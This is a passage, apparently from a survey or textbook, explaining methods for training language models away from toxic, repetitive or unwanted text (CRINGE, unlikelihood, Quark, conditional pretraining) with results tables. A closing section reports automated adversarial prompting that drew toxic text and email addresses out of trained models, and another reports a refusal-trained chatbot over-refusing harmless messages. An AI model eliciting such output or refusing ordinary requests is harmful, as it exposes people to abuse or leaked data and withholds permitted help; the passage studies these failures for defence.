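The alternative also comes from the same model that produced the bad reply. If the second most likely word is "moron", the loss often promotes it. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the model is good enough to supply reasonable candidates.

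CRINGE doesn't solve the problem of innocent tokens either. If "are" has a probability of 0.8 and the sampled alternative "were" has 0.1, CRINGE lowers the logit of "are" by 0.89, compared with 0.8 under unlikelihood. At the same α, CRINGE always lowers the logit at least as much as unlikelihood does, because p⁻ + p⁺ is at most one. As with unlikelihood, training on the good replies has to restore the probability of ordinary words.

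"Iterative" in the name refers to a second stage after the initial training. The model writes new replies to the original prompts, a classifier labels them good or bad, and training runs again on the enlarged dataset. This stage can catch a model that has replaced "idiot" with "moron". Adolphs and colleagues ran two rounds in total.

### CRINGE against unlikelihood and Director

Adolphs and colleagues compared the methods on the toxic Wikipedia comments and on DECODE, a set of dialogues with human-labelled contradictions. The percentages are the share of replies that a classifier found acceptable, and F1, here out of 100, measures performance in ordinary conversation on ConvAI2. The last two columns come from FITS, a set of conversations in which people searched for information and marked each of the chatbot's replies as good or bad.

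| Model | Safe | F1 | Consistent | F1 | FITS F1 | FITS perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 59.4% | 15.9 | 79.3% | 18.0 | 14.9 | 10.0 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 16.5 | 92.3% | 18.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
| Director | 95.2% | 16.4 | 94.7% | 17.4 | 16.8 | 9.4 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 16.5 | 95.3% | 18.4 | 17.8 | 9.5 |
| CRINGE, two rounds | 99.9% | 16.6 | 96.5% | 18.4 | 17.8 | 10.8 |

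After one round, CRINGE did about as well as Director on safety and contradiction. It outperformed unlikelihood clearly on safety, less clearly on contradiction, and only barely on FITS. A variant of Director whose two layers share weights scored 17.5 on FITS, the same as unlikelihood.

The 99.9% figure needs some caution because the classifier that measured safety also labelled the replies for the second round. Adolphs and colleagues therefore repeated the test with Perspective, a separate toxicity-scoring service. Two-round CRINGE again reached 99.9%, still ahead of unlikelihood at 93.8% but no longer ahead of Director, which reached 100%.

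The second round reduced quality somewhat on FITS. Perplexity rose from 9.5 to 10.8, worse than the baseline, and F1 on topics absent from training fell from 18.4 to 17.8, below unlikelihood's 18.5. Adolphs and colleagues suspect overfitting. Some of the safe replies were also odd. The two-round model answered one obscene message with "I'm sorry you feel that way. Do you have any pets?" An F1 score on friendly small talk wouldn't detect such replies.

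### Thumbs down from real users

Researchers had collected most of this feedback from paid workers. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) tried CRINGE on feedback from the public's conversations with Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. The labels were noisy. Crowdworkers who reviewed the replies that users had marked as nonsensical considered 53% of them good.

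Training a 3-billion-parameter model directly on the users' thumbs up and down lowered its F1 from 16.5 to 15.2. Training a reward model on cleaner labels and using it to label all the chatbot's replies worked much better. Training only on the replies labelled good gave an F1 of 16.6, and the reward model rated 90.3% of the new model's replies as good. Adding the bad replies through CRINGE raised F1 to 17.5 but left the share rated good almost unchanged at 90.4%. A second round raised F1 to 17.8 and the share to 94.5%, although the reward model was again evaluating a system trained on its own labels.

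Unsafe replies were harder to reduce. Xu and colleagues added unsafe replies from the public conversations as CRINGE negatives. F1 dropped from 17.5 to 12.3, and in the most hostile conversations the share of safe replies rose only from 59.8% to 64.8%, about the same as the original model's share.

This is far below the 99.9% on Wikipedia comments. One likely reason is that the public chatbot already had a safety filter, so the unsafe replies that reached users were the ones it had missed. Such replies probably look much like ordinary ones, with few words that mark them as unsafe.

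Xu and colleagues succeeded by training the model on a replacement for unsafe replies. They paired each unsafe context with a polite refusal that named the topic, and trained on it by ordinary likelihood. Safety in the most hostile conversations rose to 99.4%, but F1 fell to 15.6 because the model began to refuse harmless messages too. They then used CRINGE to penalise the refusal in safe conversations. F1 recovered to 17.2, and safety was 99.6%. The penalty helped here because a stock phrase in the wrong place is much easier for a model to recognise than an unsafe reply in general.

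### What a preference pair adds

CRINGE needs only good-or-bad labels. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, extended it to preference pairs and compared the two versions on the same data. The pairwise version first computes a margin M, the log-probability of the better reply minus that of the worse one. It then multiplies the whole CRINGE loss for the pair by a gate:

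g = σ((b − M)/τ)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The parameter b sets how large a margin is enough, and τ sets how gradually the gate closes. With b = 0 and τ = 1, a pair that the model ranks wrongly by a margin of 2 gets a weight of 0.88, while one that it ranks correctly by a margin of 3 gets 0.05, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model hasn't yet learned. The gate also has its own gradient, which directly widens the margin. Unlike DPO, the loss uses no reference model.

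The comparison used AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for following instructions. Every method started from the same kind of fine-tuned Llama 7B and used 10,000 human preference pairs. For binary CRINGE, Xu and colleagues labelled the preferred reply in each pair good and the other bad. A language model then compared each system's answers to 805 prompts with those of OpenAI's older Davinci-003.

| Method | Win rate, one round | Win rate, two rounds |
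|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 36.7% | – |
| Binary CRINGE | 45.9% | 47.7% |
| DPO | 50.2% | 53.6% |
| Pairwise CRINGE | 52.0% | 54.7% |

PPO, which doesn't run in rounds of this kind, scored 48.5%. The paper's headline ranking, from worst to best, is binary CRINGE, PPO, DPO and pairwise CRINGE, but it compares two rounds of CRINGE with one round of DPO. With the same number of rounds, the order doesn't change, but pairwise CRINGE's lead over DPO shrinks to between one and two points. A win rate near 50% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so that lead could be chance, and so could PPO's lead over two-round binary CRINGE.

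The gap between binary and pairwise CRINGE is clearer, at 6.1 points after one round and 7.0 after two. Still, binary CRINGE gained 9.2 points over SFT in the first round, 60% of pairwise CRINGE's 15.3-point gain, without comparing the two replies in a pair.

How the loss uses the pair also matters. Xu and colleagues tried a gate that switches off once the margin is large enough. Trained on the same pairs, this version scored 47.8% after one round, only 1.9 points above binary CRINGE. Most of the benefit therefore came from the smooth gate, and the team suspects that its extra gradient is responsible.

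The test was also somewhat unfair to binary feedback, because binary CRINGE treated every reply that lost a comparison as bad, even a good one. Labels from users who actually disliked a reply would contain fewer such mistakes, or at least different ones. The experiment measures how much a method loses by ignoring the pairing in paired data, not whether a developer with a fixed budget should collect pairs or labels.

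On a smaller repetition task with GPT-2, binary CRINGE, which ignores the pairing, reduced repetition slightly more than pairwise CRINGE. The starting model produced about 15 repeated three-token sequences per reply. One round of training cut this to 1.18 with the binary version and 1.39 with the pairwise one, compared with 0.89 in human text. But F1 fell slightly below the starting model's with the binary version and rose above it with the pairwise one.

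No independent team seems to have rerun the AlpacaFarm comparison, so the ranking depends on one paper by the group that developed CRINGE. Ethayarajh and colleagues later tested a related question with KTO, a different loss for good-or-bad labels.

### Sparing the innocent tokens

Later work measured the harm to acceptable tokens more directly, on mathematics problems. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, studied GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and compares their scores. GRPO penalises every token of a wrong answer equally.

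Deng and colleagues made a single update on one question at a time and measured how much more likely the correct answers became. For some questions their likelihood barely rose, and for others it fell. When they trained only on the right answers, without penalties for wrong ones, most of these gains became much larger. The wrong answers to the affected questions were nearly right, or right but in the wrong format.

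One question was how many numbers below 30 are both odd and prime. The wrong answer listed the primes correctly but ended its list of odd numbers at 27, so it left out 29 and counted eight numbers instead of nine. Penalising the whole answer also lowered the probability of the words "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which the correct answers need.

Their remedy compares each token of a wrong answer with the tokens of correct answers to the same question, using the network's internal representation and prediction error at each position. If lowering a token's probability would also lower the probability of the correct answers by more than a set threshold, training reduces or removes that token's penalty. This requires at least one correct answer to the same question, which a single disliked reply in a chat doesn't come with.

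The method raised the average score on five mathematics tests for every model in the experiments. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 41.1% to 41.9%, while training on right answers alone gave 39.8%, so the penalties still helped. Qwen2.5-3B rose from 33.9% to 36.3%. Much of the improvement comes from two small competition sets. For the 1.5B model, solving one more of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 accounts for most of the gain, and for the 3B model, scores fell on two of the other three tests.

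## Quark: reward tokens learned from a model's own samples

Reward conditioning does not penalize the harmless tokens in a disliked reply, because it never directly lowers the probability of bad text. Training makes "You are a complete idiot" more likely after the label for bad text, and whoever later runs the model always supplies the label for good text.

### Control codes and requested scores

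In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 GB of text, with control codes in front of the passages. A code names the source or type of the text, such as Wikipedia, Horror or Reviews. The loss is the usual one, except that the probability of each token depends on the code as well as the earlier tokens. Given the prompt "A knife", the model wrote a scene with screaming and a spider under the Horror code, and a satisfied customer's comment under the Reviews code.

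CTRL's review code could also include a star rating, which made it an early quality label. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) used high and low ratings to steer CTRL towards positive or negative text.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the same idea to reinforcement learning, where an agent takes a series of actions and collects rewards. Each step of a recorded attempt is represented by the sum of the rewards still to come, the situation and the action. A Transformer learns to predict the action from the rest. At test time, the user enters a high total as the target, and the software subtracts each reward as the agent collects it. In a small demonstration, a model trained only on random walks through a graph found the shortest paths when the target was the highest possible total.

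On nine datasets from simulated running and walking robots, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, on a scale where 100 is expert level. Conservative Q-learning, an established reinforcement learning method, averaged 63.9, and imitating all the recorded actions without the returns averaged 46.4. But Chen and colleagues found that imitating only the best-scoring part of each dataset often worked about as well as the Decision Transformer, so it was unclear how much the low-scoring data contributed.

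### The algorithm

Unlike the Decision Transformer, which learns from a fixed set of recordings, *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) trains a language model on data the model generates itself, and keeps adding to that data. Quark, short for "Quantized Reward Konditioning", needs a pretrained model, a set of prompts and a program that scores text. It adds K reward tokens to the model's vocabulary.

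1. The model writes a continuation for each prompt. The scorer rates the continuations, and all of them go into a data pool.
2. A program sorts the pool by score and cuts it into K equal parts, or quantiles. Each text gets the reward token of its quantile, from r₁ for the worst to r_K for the best.
3. Training picks a quantile at random and then a text from it. It puts the reward token before the prompt and raises the likelihood of the text, with a penalty for moving away from the original model.
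4. The model writes new continuations with r_K in front of every prompt. These join the pool, the program sorts it again, and training continues.

After training, the software puts r_K in front of every user's prompt.

A reward token marks a sample's quantile in the current pool rather than a fixed score. With five quantiles, r₅ marks the best fifth, so the score a sample needs for r₅ rises as better samples are added. The best token therefore always has plenty of examples, whereas a fixed target score might have few.

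For a prompt x and a text y with reward token r, the loss is

−log p(y | x, r) + β × the sum over positions of KL(p₀ ‖ p)

Here p₀ is the original model's next-token distribution without a reward token, and p is the trained model's distribution with one. Quark computes this divergence exactly at each position by summing over the whole vocabulary, whereas RLHF implementations usually estimate it from the sampled token alone.

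Suppose the original probabilities of "good", "fine" and "garbage" are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and training has changed them to 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05. The exact divergence is 0.23. An estimate from a single sampled token would be −0.18 for "good", −0.34 for "fine" or 1.61 for "garbage", so the exact divergence is a much steadier training signal.

The penalty also limits how far Quark can suppress a token. Let q be the distribution of the next token among texts with a given label, and p₀ the original model's distribution. The loss at that position is lowest when the model's distribution is (q + βp₀)/(1 + β), a mixture of the two. Lu and colleagues set β to 0.05 for toxicity, so a token that never appears in the best quantile would still keep about 5% of its original probability.

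### Conditioning as Bayes' rule

Take the simplest case, with one label for good text and one for bad. By Bayes' rule,

p(y | x, good) = p(y | x) × p(good | x, y) / p(good | x)

The denominator is the same for every answer to a prompt, so the probability of an answer given the good label is proportional to p(y | x) × p(good | x, y). Conditioning reweights the model's existing answers by how likely each is to earn that label. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) derives the same formula for agents that condition on a return, and *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses it.

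Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are bad, and a labeller is right 95% of the time on both good and bad text. Of 1,000 outputs, 900 are good and 855 of those get the good label. Of the 100 bad ones, 5 get it by mistake. The good label then covers 860 outputs, of which 5 are bad, so a model that conditions on it produces bad text about 0.6% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the model learns the conditional distribution exactly. A real network is trained on limited data and may partly ignore the label. Quark's penalty also changes the result. For outputs one token long, a β of 0.05 would raise the bad share from 0.6% to about 1.0%.

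Director explicitly performs a similar multiplication at every token. In reward conditioning, only complete texts have labels, and the language model learns the product from examples.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, show that the conditional distribution also maximises a familiar reinforcement learning objective, the reward minus the KL divergence from the original model. The reward is log p(good | x, y), and the KL term has a weight of 1. In the example, a good answer gets a reward of −0.05 and a bad one −3.0.

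A developer using PPO can suppress bad answers more strongly by lowering the weight on the KL term. With reward conditioning, the developer can instead sample from the improved model and label the new samples. If the labeller's mistakes were independent each time, a second round would cut the bad share from 0.6% to 0.03%. But if the labeller always passes the same bad outputs, more rounds won't remove them. In the example, their share of all outputs even rises from 0.50% to 0.58%.

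### Toxicity

Lu and colleagues tested Quark on GPT-2 large with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic text from language models. They trained on 85,000 prompts with five quantiles. Perspective, Google's toxicity-rating service, scored the text. In the first test, each model wrote 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts. A second test used WritingPrompts, a set of story ideas that none of the models had trained on.

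The toxicity columns below show the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations is toxic according to Perspective. Perplexity here measures how poorly the larger GPT-2 XL predicts the model's output, so lower values suggest more fluent text.

| Model | Toxic, main test | Perplexity | Toxic, story prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | .520 | 11.31 | .610 | 12.99 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | .360 | 31.21 | .363 | 38.11 |
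| DExperts | .128 | 32.41 | .156 | 42.53 |
| PPO | .044 | 14.27 | .048 | 15.49 |
| Quark | .035 | 12.47 | .018 | 14.49 |

DExperts steers GPT-2's choice of each token with two extra models, one trained on acceptable text and one on toxic text, without changing GPT-2's weights. Quark beat it on both measures. Training on non-toxic text alone left most of the toxicity, which fits the earlier finding that likelihood training on good answers does little to suppress bad ones.

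If every prompt were equally risky, the main test's figures would mean that 2.9% of GPT-2's individual continuations were toxic, compared with 0.14% of Quark's. The text became only slightly less varied, with the ratio of distinct two-word sequences to text length falling from 0.85 to 0.80, the same as for PPO.

Quark's lead over PPO on the main test is less certain. With 10,000 prompts, a gap of .009 is too large to come from the choice of prompts, but Lu and colleagues didn't repeat the training with different random seeds, so the gap could come from an unusually good or bad run. The gap on story prompts is wider, with Quark at .018 and PPO at .048. Lu and colleagues also used Perspective's scores both to train the two methods and to evaluate them.

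Human raters compared pairs of continuations for 100 prompts from each set. On the main test, they rated Quark less toxic than GPT-2 in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. Against both PPO and the model trained only on non-toxic text, they rated Quark less toxic in 12% and more toxic in 12%, although Perspective scored the latter model's text as far more toxic than Quark's. Most single continuations aren't toxic under any of these methods, so a comparison of this size can easily miss a real difference. On story prompts, raters judged Quark less toxic than PPO in 15% of comparisons and more toxic in 8%.

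Quark was also tested on steering sentiment, and this test included CTRL with its rating codes. On neutral prompts, 50% of GPT-2's continuations were positive, compared with 62% for CTRL with a high rating, 94% for PPO and 95% for Quark. CTRL is a different model that learned its ratings from product reviews, so the test doesn't isolate the benefit of learning labels from the model's own samples. But CTRL's smaller gain shows that a label learned on one kind of text may have a weak effect on another.

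### Repetition

Welleck helped develop both Quark and the unlikelihood loss, and the Quark paper compares how well they reduce repetition. For this comparison, Quark started from a small GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia text and sorted samples into eight quantiles by a score that was higher for texts with fewer repeated sequences of two, three or four tokens.

In the table, rep-2 is the percentage of two-token sequences that are repeats in text generated with greedy search. Perplexity is computed in the usual way on human-written text. The last column gives human ratings of overall quality out of 5.

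| Training | Rep-2 | Perplexity | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 69.21 | 24.23 | 1.96 |
| Unlikelihood | 24.12 | 28.57 | 3.00 |
| Quark | 39.89 | 26.22 | 2.77 |
| Quark and unlikelihood | 18.76 | 27.97 | 3.87 |

Unlikelihood training alone beat Quark alone on repetition. Lu and colleagues weren't surprised, because the unlikelihood loss penalises repetition directly. It also identifies each repeated token, while Quark's scorer gives one number for a whole passage, so the model has to learn what low-scoring passages have in common.

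Combining Quark with unlikelihood training worked better than either method alone, and its rating came close to the 4.07 that raters gave real Wikipedia text. It also had slightly lower perplexity than unlikelihood training alone. The methods seem to complement each other, since unlikelihood training penalises specific tokens and Quark favours passages that are varied as a whole. But Lu and colleagues took the likelihood and unlikelihood results from an earlier paper, and their own runs included much extra training, so part of the gain may have another cause.

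### Which parts matter

Lu and colleagues then changed one part of the toxicity method at a time. The table gives the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged over the prompts in a validation set.

| New samples come from | Training uses | Highest toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, best token | All quantiles | .194 | 12.72 |
| Current model, random tokens | All quantiles | .286 | 12.40 |
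| Original model | All quantiles | .291 | 12.53 |
| Current model, best token | Best quantile only | .115 | 21.92 |
| Current model, no tokens | Best quantile only | .263 | 14.19 |

Sampling with the best token was essential. With random tokens, many new samples resemble the mediocre ones already in the pool, so the reward needed to reach the best quantile rises more slowly. Sampling only from the original model had a similar effect and gave a .183 chance of a toxic output in 25 attempts, compared with .035 for the full method.

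The .183 figure also tests the assumption behind the Bayes calculation. The best fifth of the original model's outputs should contain almost nothing that Perspective scores as toxic, so a model that had learned the conditional distribution exactly would almost never produce toxic text after the best token. The trained model still did so for nearly one prompt in five. The KL penalty probably explains some of this, and imperfect learning the rest.

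Training on the best quantile alone reduced toxicity further, to a 0.014 chance of any toxic output in 25 attempts, but perplexity rose by more than two thirds. The measure of distinct two-word sequences also fell, from 0.79 to 0.43. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to a small set of texts.

In theory, training on the best quantile alone has the same target as training on all of them, because the exact distribution after the best token depends only on texts that carry that token. The lower quantiles can help only because the model uses the same weights under every token. It learns grammar and variety from the whole pool, and the contrast between tokens helps it separate those skills from toxicity.

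The last two rows of the table both describe training on the best quantile only, one with a reward token and one without. The version with the token was much less toxic and much less fluent than the version without it, which is hard to explain because a token that never changes carries no information.

Using more quantiles lowered toxicity and slightly worsened fluency. The best token covers the top third of the pool with three quantiles and the top ninth with nine, so conditioning on it targets a smaller, better set of texts. Sampling more often, with the same total amount of training, also lowered toxicity.

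The KL penalty had a modest effect. Removing it raised perplexity on the validation set from 12.72 to 13.29 and lowered the chance of a toxic output from .035 to .031. The single-token estimate was worse than no penalty on both measures, at 13.86 and .038. Raising β made the text more fluent and a little more toxic, as expected from the mixture formula.

### Bad text under the other tokens

In the example with 1,000 outputs, 140 have the bad label, and 95 of those are actually bad. Conditioning on that label raises the share of bad text from 10% to 68%. The average share across both labels, weighted by their frequency, is still 10%, because conditioning sorts the bad outputs without removing any.

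Quark improves on this somewhat because its pool keeps changing. During training, toxicity fell under every reward token, probably because better samples kept raising the score needed for each quantile. The lowest-reward token still produced the most toxic text at every stage. Lu and colleagues suggest that developers delete the low-reward tokens before releasing the model, but acknowledge that this wouldn't fully prevent misuse. Anyone with the weights could train a new token to replace a deleted one. Reward conditioning is therefore better suited to a company that controls every prompt than to one that publishes its models.

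The method also reproduces the scorer's mistakes. If Perspective rates a coded insult as harmless, the insult can get the best token, and training will then make it more likely. Lu and colleagues warn that Perspective reflects social biases and that their models inherit them. Any method that trains on an automatic score, including PPO, has the same weakness.

### When a good result was luck

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a choice of three actions. The first always pays 1. The second is a gamble that pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. The third is a gamble that never pays 1. The recorded data contain each action equally often, so a third of the records with a payoff of 1 are lucky gambles. A model that has learned these records perfectly therefore gambles a third of the time when asked for a payoff of 1, and its average payoff is −0.17. More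 data wouldn't help, because the model has already learned the records correctly.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues worked out when requesting a high return is safe. They prove that the average result falls short of the requested return by at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

Here ε is an upper bound on the chance that an action doesn't have its usual effect, α is the smallest share of recorded attempts from any starting point that reach the requested return, and H is the number of steps. If nothing is random, ε is zero and the agent gets the requested return, as long as some recorded attempts reached it. If very few did, 1/α is large and even a little randomness can keep the agent from getting that return.

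One of their examples shows how the recorded behaviour can limit the agent's reward. Suppose a good action earns a reward of 1 in 90% of cases but makes up only 10% of the data, while a poor action earns a reward of 1 in 10% of cases and makes up the other 90%. The good action is nine times as likely to earn the reward, but the poor one is nine times as common in the data, so the two factors cancel when the agent is conditioned on a reward of 1. It chooses each action half the time and averages 0.5, when always choosing the good action would average 0.9.

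Quark's toxicity test largely avoids these problems because the model's whole text counts as one action, and Perspective presumably gives the same text the same score each time. Luck matters more when the labels come from users with different tastes, or when a program checks only the final answer to a question. Suppose a model guesses on half of a set of four-option questions and reasons with 90% accuracy on the rest. Conditioning on correct answers lowers the share of guesses from 50% to 22% but does not eliminate them.

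Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, groups the recorded attempts so that an attempt's group does not depend on how lucky it was, then labels each attempt with its group's average return for training. This raised performance on the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, from 0.57 to 0.81 out of a possible 1, and on Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent from 0.80 to 0.99. A rough equivalent for text would be to average several people's ratings of an answer before assigning its token.

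Brandfonbrener and colleagues also show that return conditioning can't generally combine the good beginning of one attempt with the good ending of another. For text, this means that if a well-written passage has an insult in its last line, the whole passage gets a low-reward token. The good lines then don't count as examples of good writing, though they aren't penalised as they would be in unlikelihood training.

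### Later versions

DPO and reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO have largely overtaken reward tokens for training chat and reasoning models. Other researchers have used quality labels in pretraining and in training chat models on rated answers, and several have extended Quark.

Quark uses one score, but a text can be good in one way and bad in another, such as polite but wrong. MaRio, the method in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* (Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), gives each text several reward tokens at once. The paper used it to train a model with 0.7 billion parameters to explain its answers to questions, with separate tokens for plausibility, variety, support for the correct answer, and accuracy. Human judges compared MaRio's explanations with those from the same model after SFT, and preferred only MaRio's for between 67% and 83% of questions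 on five datasets.

MaRio's gain over filtering was smaller. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy was 57.6% after SFT, 61.6% after filtering (training on explanations that led to correct answers), and 65.1% for the better version of MaRio. On two of the other datasets, MaRio beat filtering by less than half a point.

Luo and colleagues replaced the reward token with written feedback. They argue that a score loses too much information, because a correct but wordy answer and a concise one full of typos might both get 0.8. They put the feedback on a response before the instruction and train the model to produce that response. The user later supplies the feedback that an ideal response would get. A second stage repeats Quark's loop, in which the model generates responses conditioned on positive feedback, receives new feedback on them and trains again.

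Luo and colleagues report that this matched or beat rejection fine-tuning and GRPO in pilot experiments. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models trained on written feedback may learn to follow it even when it is wrong.

*RC-GRPO* (2026) combines reward tokens with GRPO to train models that call software tools over several turns. Starting from ordinary SFT, Qwen2.5-7B completed 48.75% of the test tasks after plain GRPO and 46.25% after GRPO with reward tokens. Starting from fine-tuning with reward tokens, it completed 73.75% and 85.00%, respectively. Most of the improvement came from the fine-tuning stage. The scores are multiples of 1.25 points, which suggests that the test had only 80 tasks. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the extra gain from using reward tokens during GRPO was only two tasks.

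Researchers are also still revising how they give the label to the model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the Decision Transformer performs better when it receives only the latest target return instead of the whole series (*Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*). *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains one language model to work at a range of risk levels and compares putting the chosen level in the prompt with feeding it into the attention layers or the logits.

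## Labelling unwanted text in pretraining: five objectives compared

Quark adds its reward tokens to a model that has already learned to write toxic text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) asked whether developers should instead mark bad text from the first step of pretraining. They trained models from scratch on the same data with five objectives, including unlikelihood and a form of reward conditioning, and tested them all the same way.

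### Five treatments of a bad sentence

A program splits each document into segments (sentences or lines of code) and gives each segment a score R, which is higher for better text. Plain likelihood training ignores R and maximises log p for every segment. The five alternatives use R as follows.

| Objective | What training maximises | What happens to a bad segment |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | log p(document) if its average R is above a threshold t, otherwise 0 | It disappears if the whole document scores badly; otherwise the model learns it like any other text |
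| Conditional training | log p(label, segment, label, segment, …) | The model learns to write it after a "bad" token |
| Unlikelihood | log p(segment) if R is above t, otherwise α × the sum of log(1 − p(token)) | Every token in it loses probability |
| Reward-weighted regression | log p(segment) × exp(R/β) | It gains probability, but more slowly |
| Advantage-weighted regression | log p(token) × exp((R − V)/β) | It gains probability more slowly the further R falls below the expected score V |

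Conditional training is reward conditioning with two control tokens, a good token for segments that reach the threshold and a bad token for the rest. Labelling segments individually worked much better than labelling the whole document once. About 1% of segments had no label, so that the model would also learn to handle ordinary text. Generation starts with the good token, and the bad token is blocked.

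The two regression methods come from reinforcement learning. Their weights are positive for any score, so neither method trains the model to make a bad segment less likely. For toxicity, R was minus the probability that a segment is toxic, and β was 1. Under reward-weighted regression, a harmless sentence therefore had a weight of about 1, and an insult scored as toxic with probability 1 had a weight of 0.37, so the model was still trained to produce the insult.

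For personal information, R was minus the number of detected items per character, and reward-weighted regression used a β of 10. A 100-character sentence with two phone numbers would have a weight of 0.998, practically the same as the weight of 1 it would have in plain likelihood training.

### The three tasks

All the models had 124 million parameters and the architecture of the smallest GPT-2. They were trained on 3.32 billion tokens, about the best amount for a model of that size according to the scaling laws of the time.

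The first task was to avoid toxic text, and a classifier called Detoxify scored the toxicity. The second was to avoid personal information. Its detector looked for email addresses, phone numbers and similar items, but also for any name of a person, place or organisation. The third was to write Python code that follows PEP8, the language's style guide, and a standard checking program counted the violations.

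To measure unwanted output, Korbak and colleagues sampled 4,096 texts from each model without a prompt and averaged the texts' scores. They measured ability with several benchmarks and with the KL divergence from GPT-3, a far larger model. They point out that this divergence favours models trained by plain likelihood, because GPT-3 was trained that way.

### Unwanted output and lost ability

Conditional training cut the average toxicity score from .0141 to .0011, a 13-fold reduction. Filtering came first or second on every task and beat conditional training on code style. The two regression methods improved only slightly on plain likelihood training. Unlikelihood reduced toxicity considerably but had little effect on personal information or code style.

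The table shows average results on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, after further training on each task.

| Objective | Toxicity models | Personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

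A network with no pretraining scored 53.4, so reward-weighted regression had learned very little from the toxicity data. This may be due more to batch size than to the method's reward weighting. On the toxicity task, both regression methods used batches 16 times as large as the other methods did, so they made about a sixteenth as many updates for the same number of tokens. On the personal information task, where every method used the same batch size, most of the gap disappeared.

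Unlikelihood did very poorly on the toxicity version of LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, while conditional training scored slightly higher than plain likelihood. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, every other method scored below plain likelihood, and unlikelihood scored lowest. The one exception was filtering, which matched plain likelihood when each model had 100 attempts per problem.

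Korbak and colleagues judged conditional training best because it was the only method that always offered one of the best trade-offs between unwanted output and divergence from GPT-3. On each task, no other method that used the scores beat it on both measures. Filtering also produced little unwanted text, but its models diverged most from GPT-3 on the personal information and code tasks. A model trained on filtered data sees the remaining documents repeatedly, whereas a conditionally trained model also learns grammar and facts from bad segments.

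### Why unlikelihood was so uneven

Korbak and colleagues call the success of unlikelihood training highly task-dependent but don't explain the difference in detail. It likely depends on which tokens are penalized. Slurs are rare in good text, so likelihood training on that text seldom restores their probability, as with "idiot" in the dialogue example. But phone numbers consist of digits, and a line of badly formatted code consists mostly of ordinary code. These tokens are common in good text, so the likelihood term raises the probabilities that the penalty lowers.

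The settings probably also mattered. The penalty had a weight of 1 on the first two tasks but only 0.01 on code. The threshold listed for toxicity is 0.00078, presumably a probability. If so, training penalised every token even in sentences that the classifier scored as 99.9% likely to be harmless, which would explain much of the lost ability.

A later experiment supports this explanation. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, continued the pretraining of OLMo 1B, an open model, on about 4 billion tokens, roughly 5% of them from Reddit documents with toxic content. The model got slightly worse when they applied the unlikelihood loss to possibly toxic sentences as well as definitely toxic ones, so they restricted the loss to sentences with a toxicity score above 0.99.

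Even then, perplexity on harmless Reddit text was higher with the penalty (17.91) than after plain likelihood training on all the same text (17.41). On the original pretraining text, the methods hardly differed. The penalty seems to have pushed the model away from Reddit's style in general as well as from its insults.

Wang and colleagues also tried leaving toxic tokens out of the loss. These tokens still serve as context for later words, but training neither raises nor lowers their probability directly. The resulting model had a perplexity of 17.14 on harmless Reddit text. Both this model and the unlikelihood model recognised toxic comments better than the model trained on all the text with plain likelihood, and both generated less toxic text. Leaving tokens out of the loss gives a weaker negative signal than penalising them, but it does much less damage when the classifier labels a harmless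 sentence as toxic.

### Adversarial prompts

A model that rarely insults anyone unprompted may still produce insults when a user provokes it. Korbak and colleagues used InstructGPT, an instruction-following model from OpenAI, to write adversarial prompts. In each of ten rounds, they gave it four prompts, chosen mostly from those that had worked best so far, and it wrote 20 new ones.

Conditional training and filtering were usually the most robust to adversarial prompts. On toxicity and personal information, these prompts drew up to ten times less unwanted output from the conditional model than from the plain one. But unlikelihood was by far the most robust on toxicity. The most effective prompt against the plain model produced replies with an average toxicity score of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for conditional training and 0.008 for unlikelihood.

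Direct penalties therefore have an advantage when the bad tokens are easy to identify. But unlikelihood was the least robust method on personal information, worse even than plain likelihood.

Conditional training also has a weakness that the average over all the adversarial prompts does not show. On personal information, the worst prompt for the conditional model was a list of five AOL email addresses, and the model's replies to it scored 0.058, compared with 0.036 for the plain model's worst prompt. No method's scores levelled off within the ten rounds, so a longer search would probably have found worse prompts for all of them.

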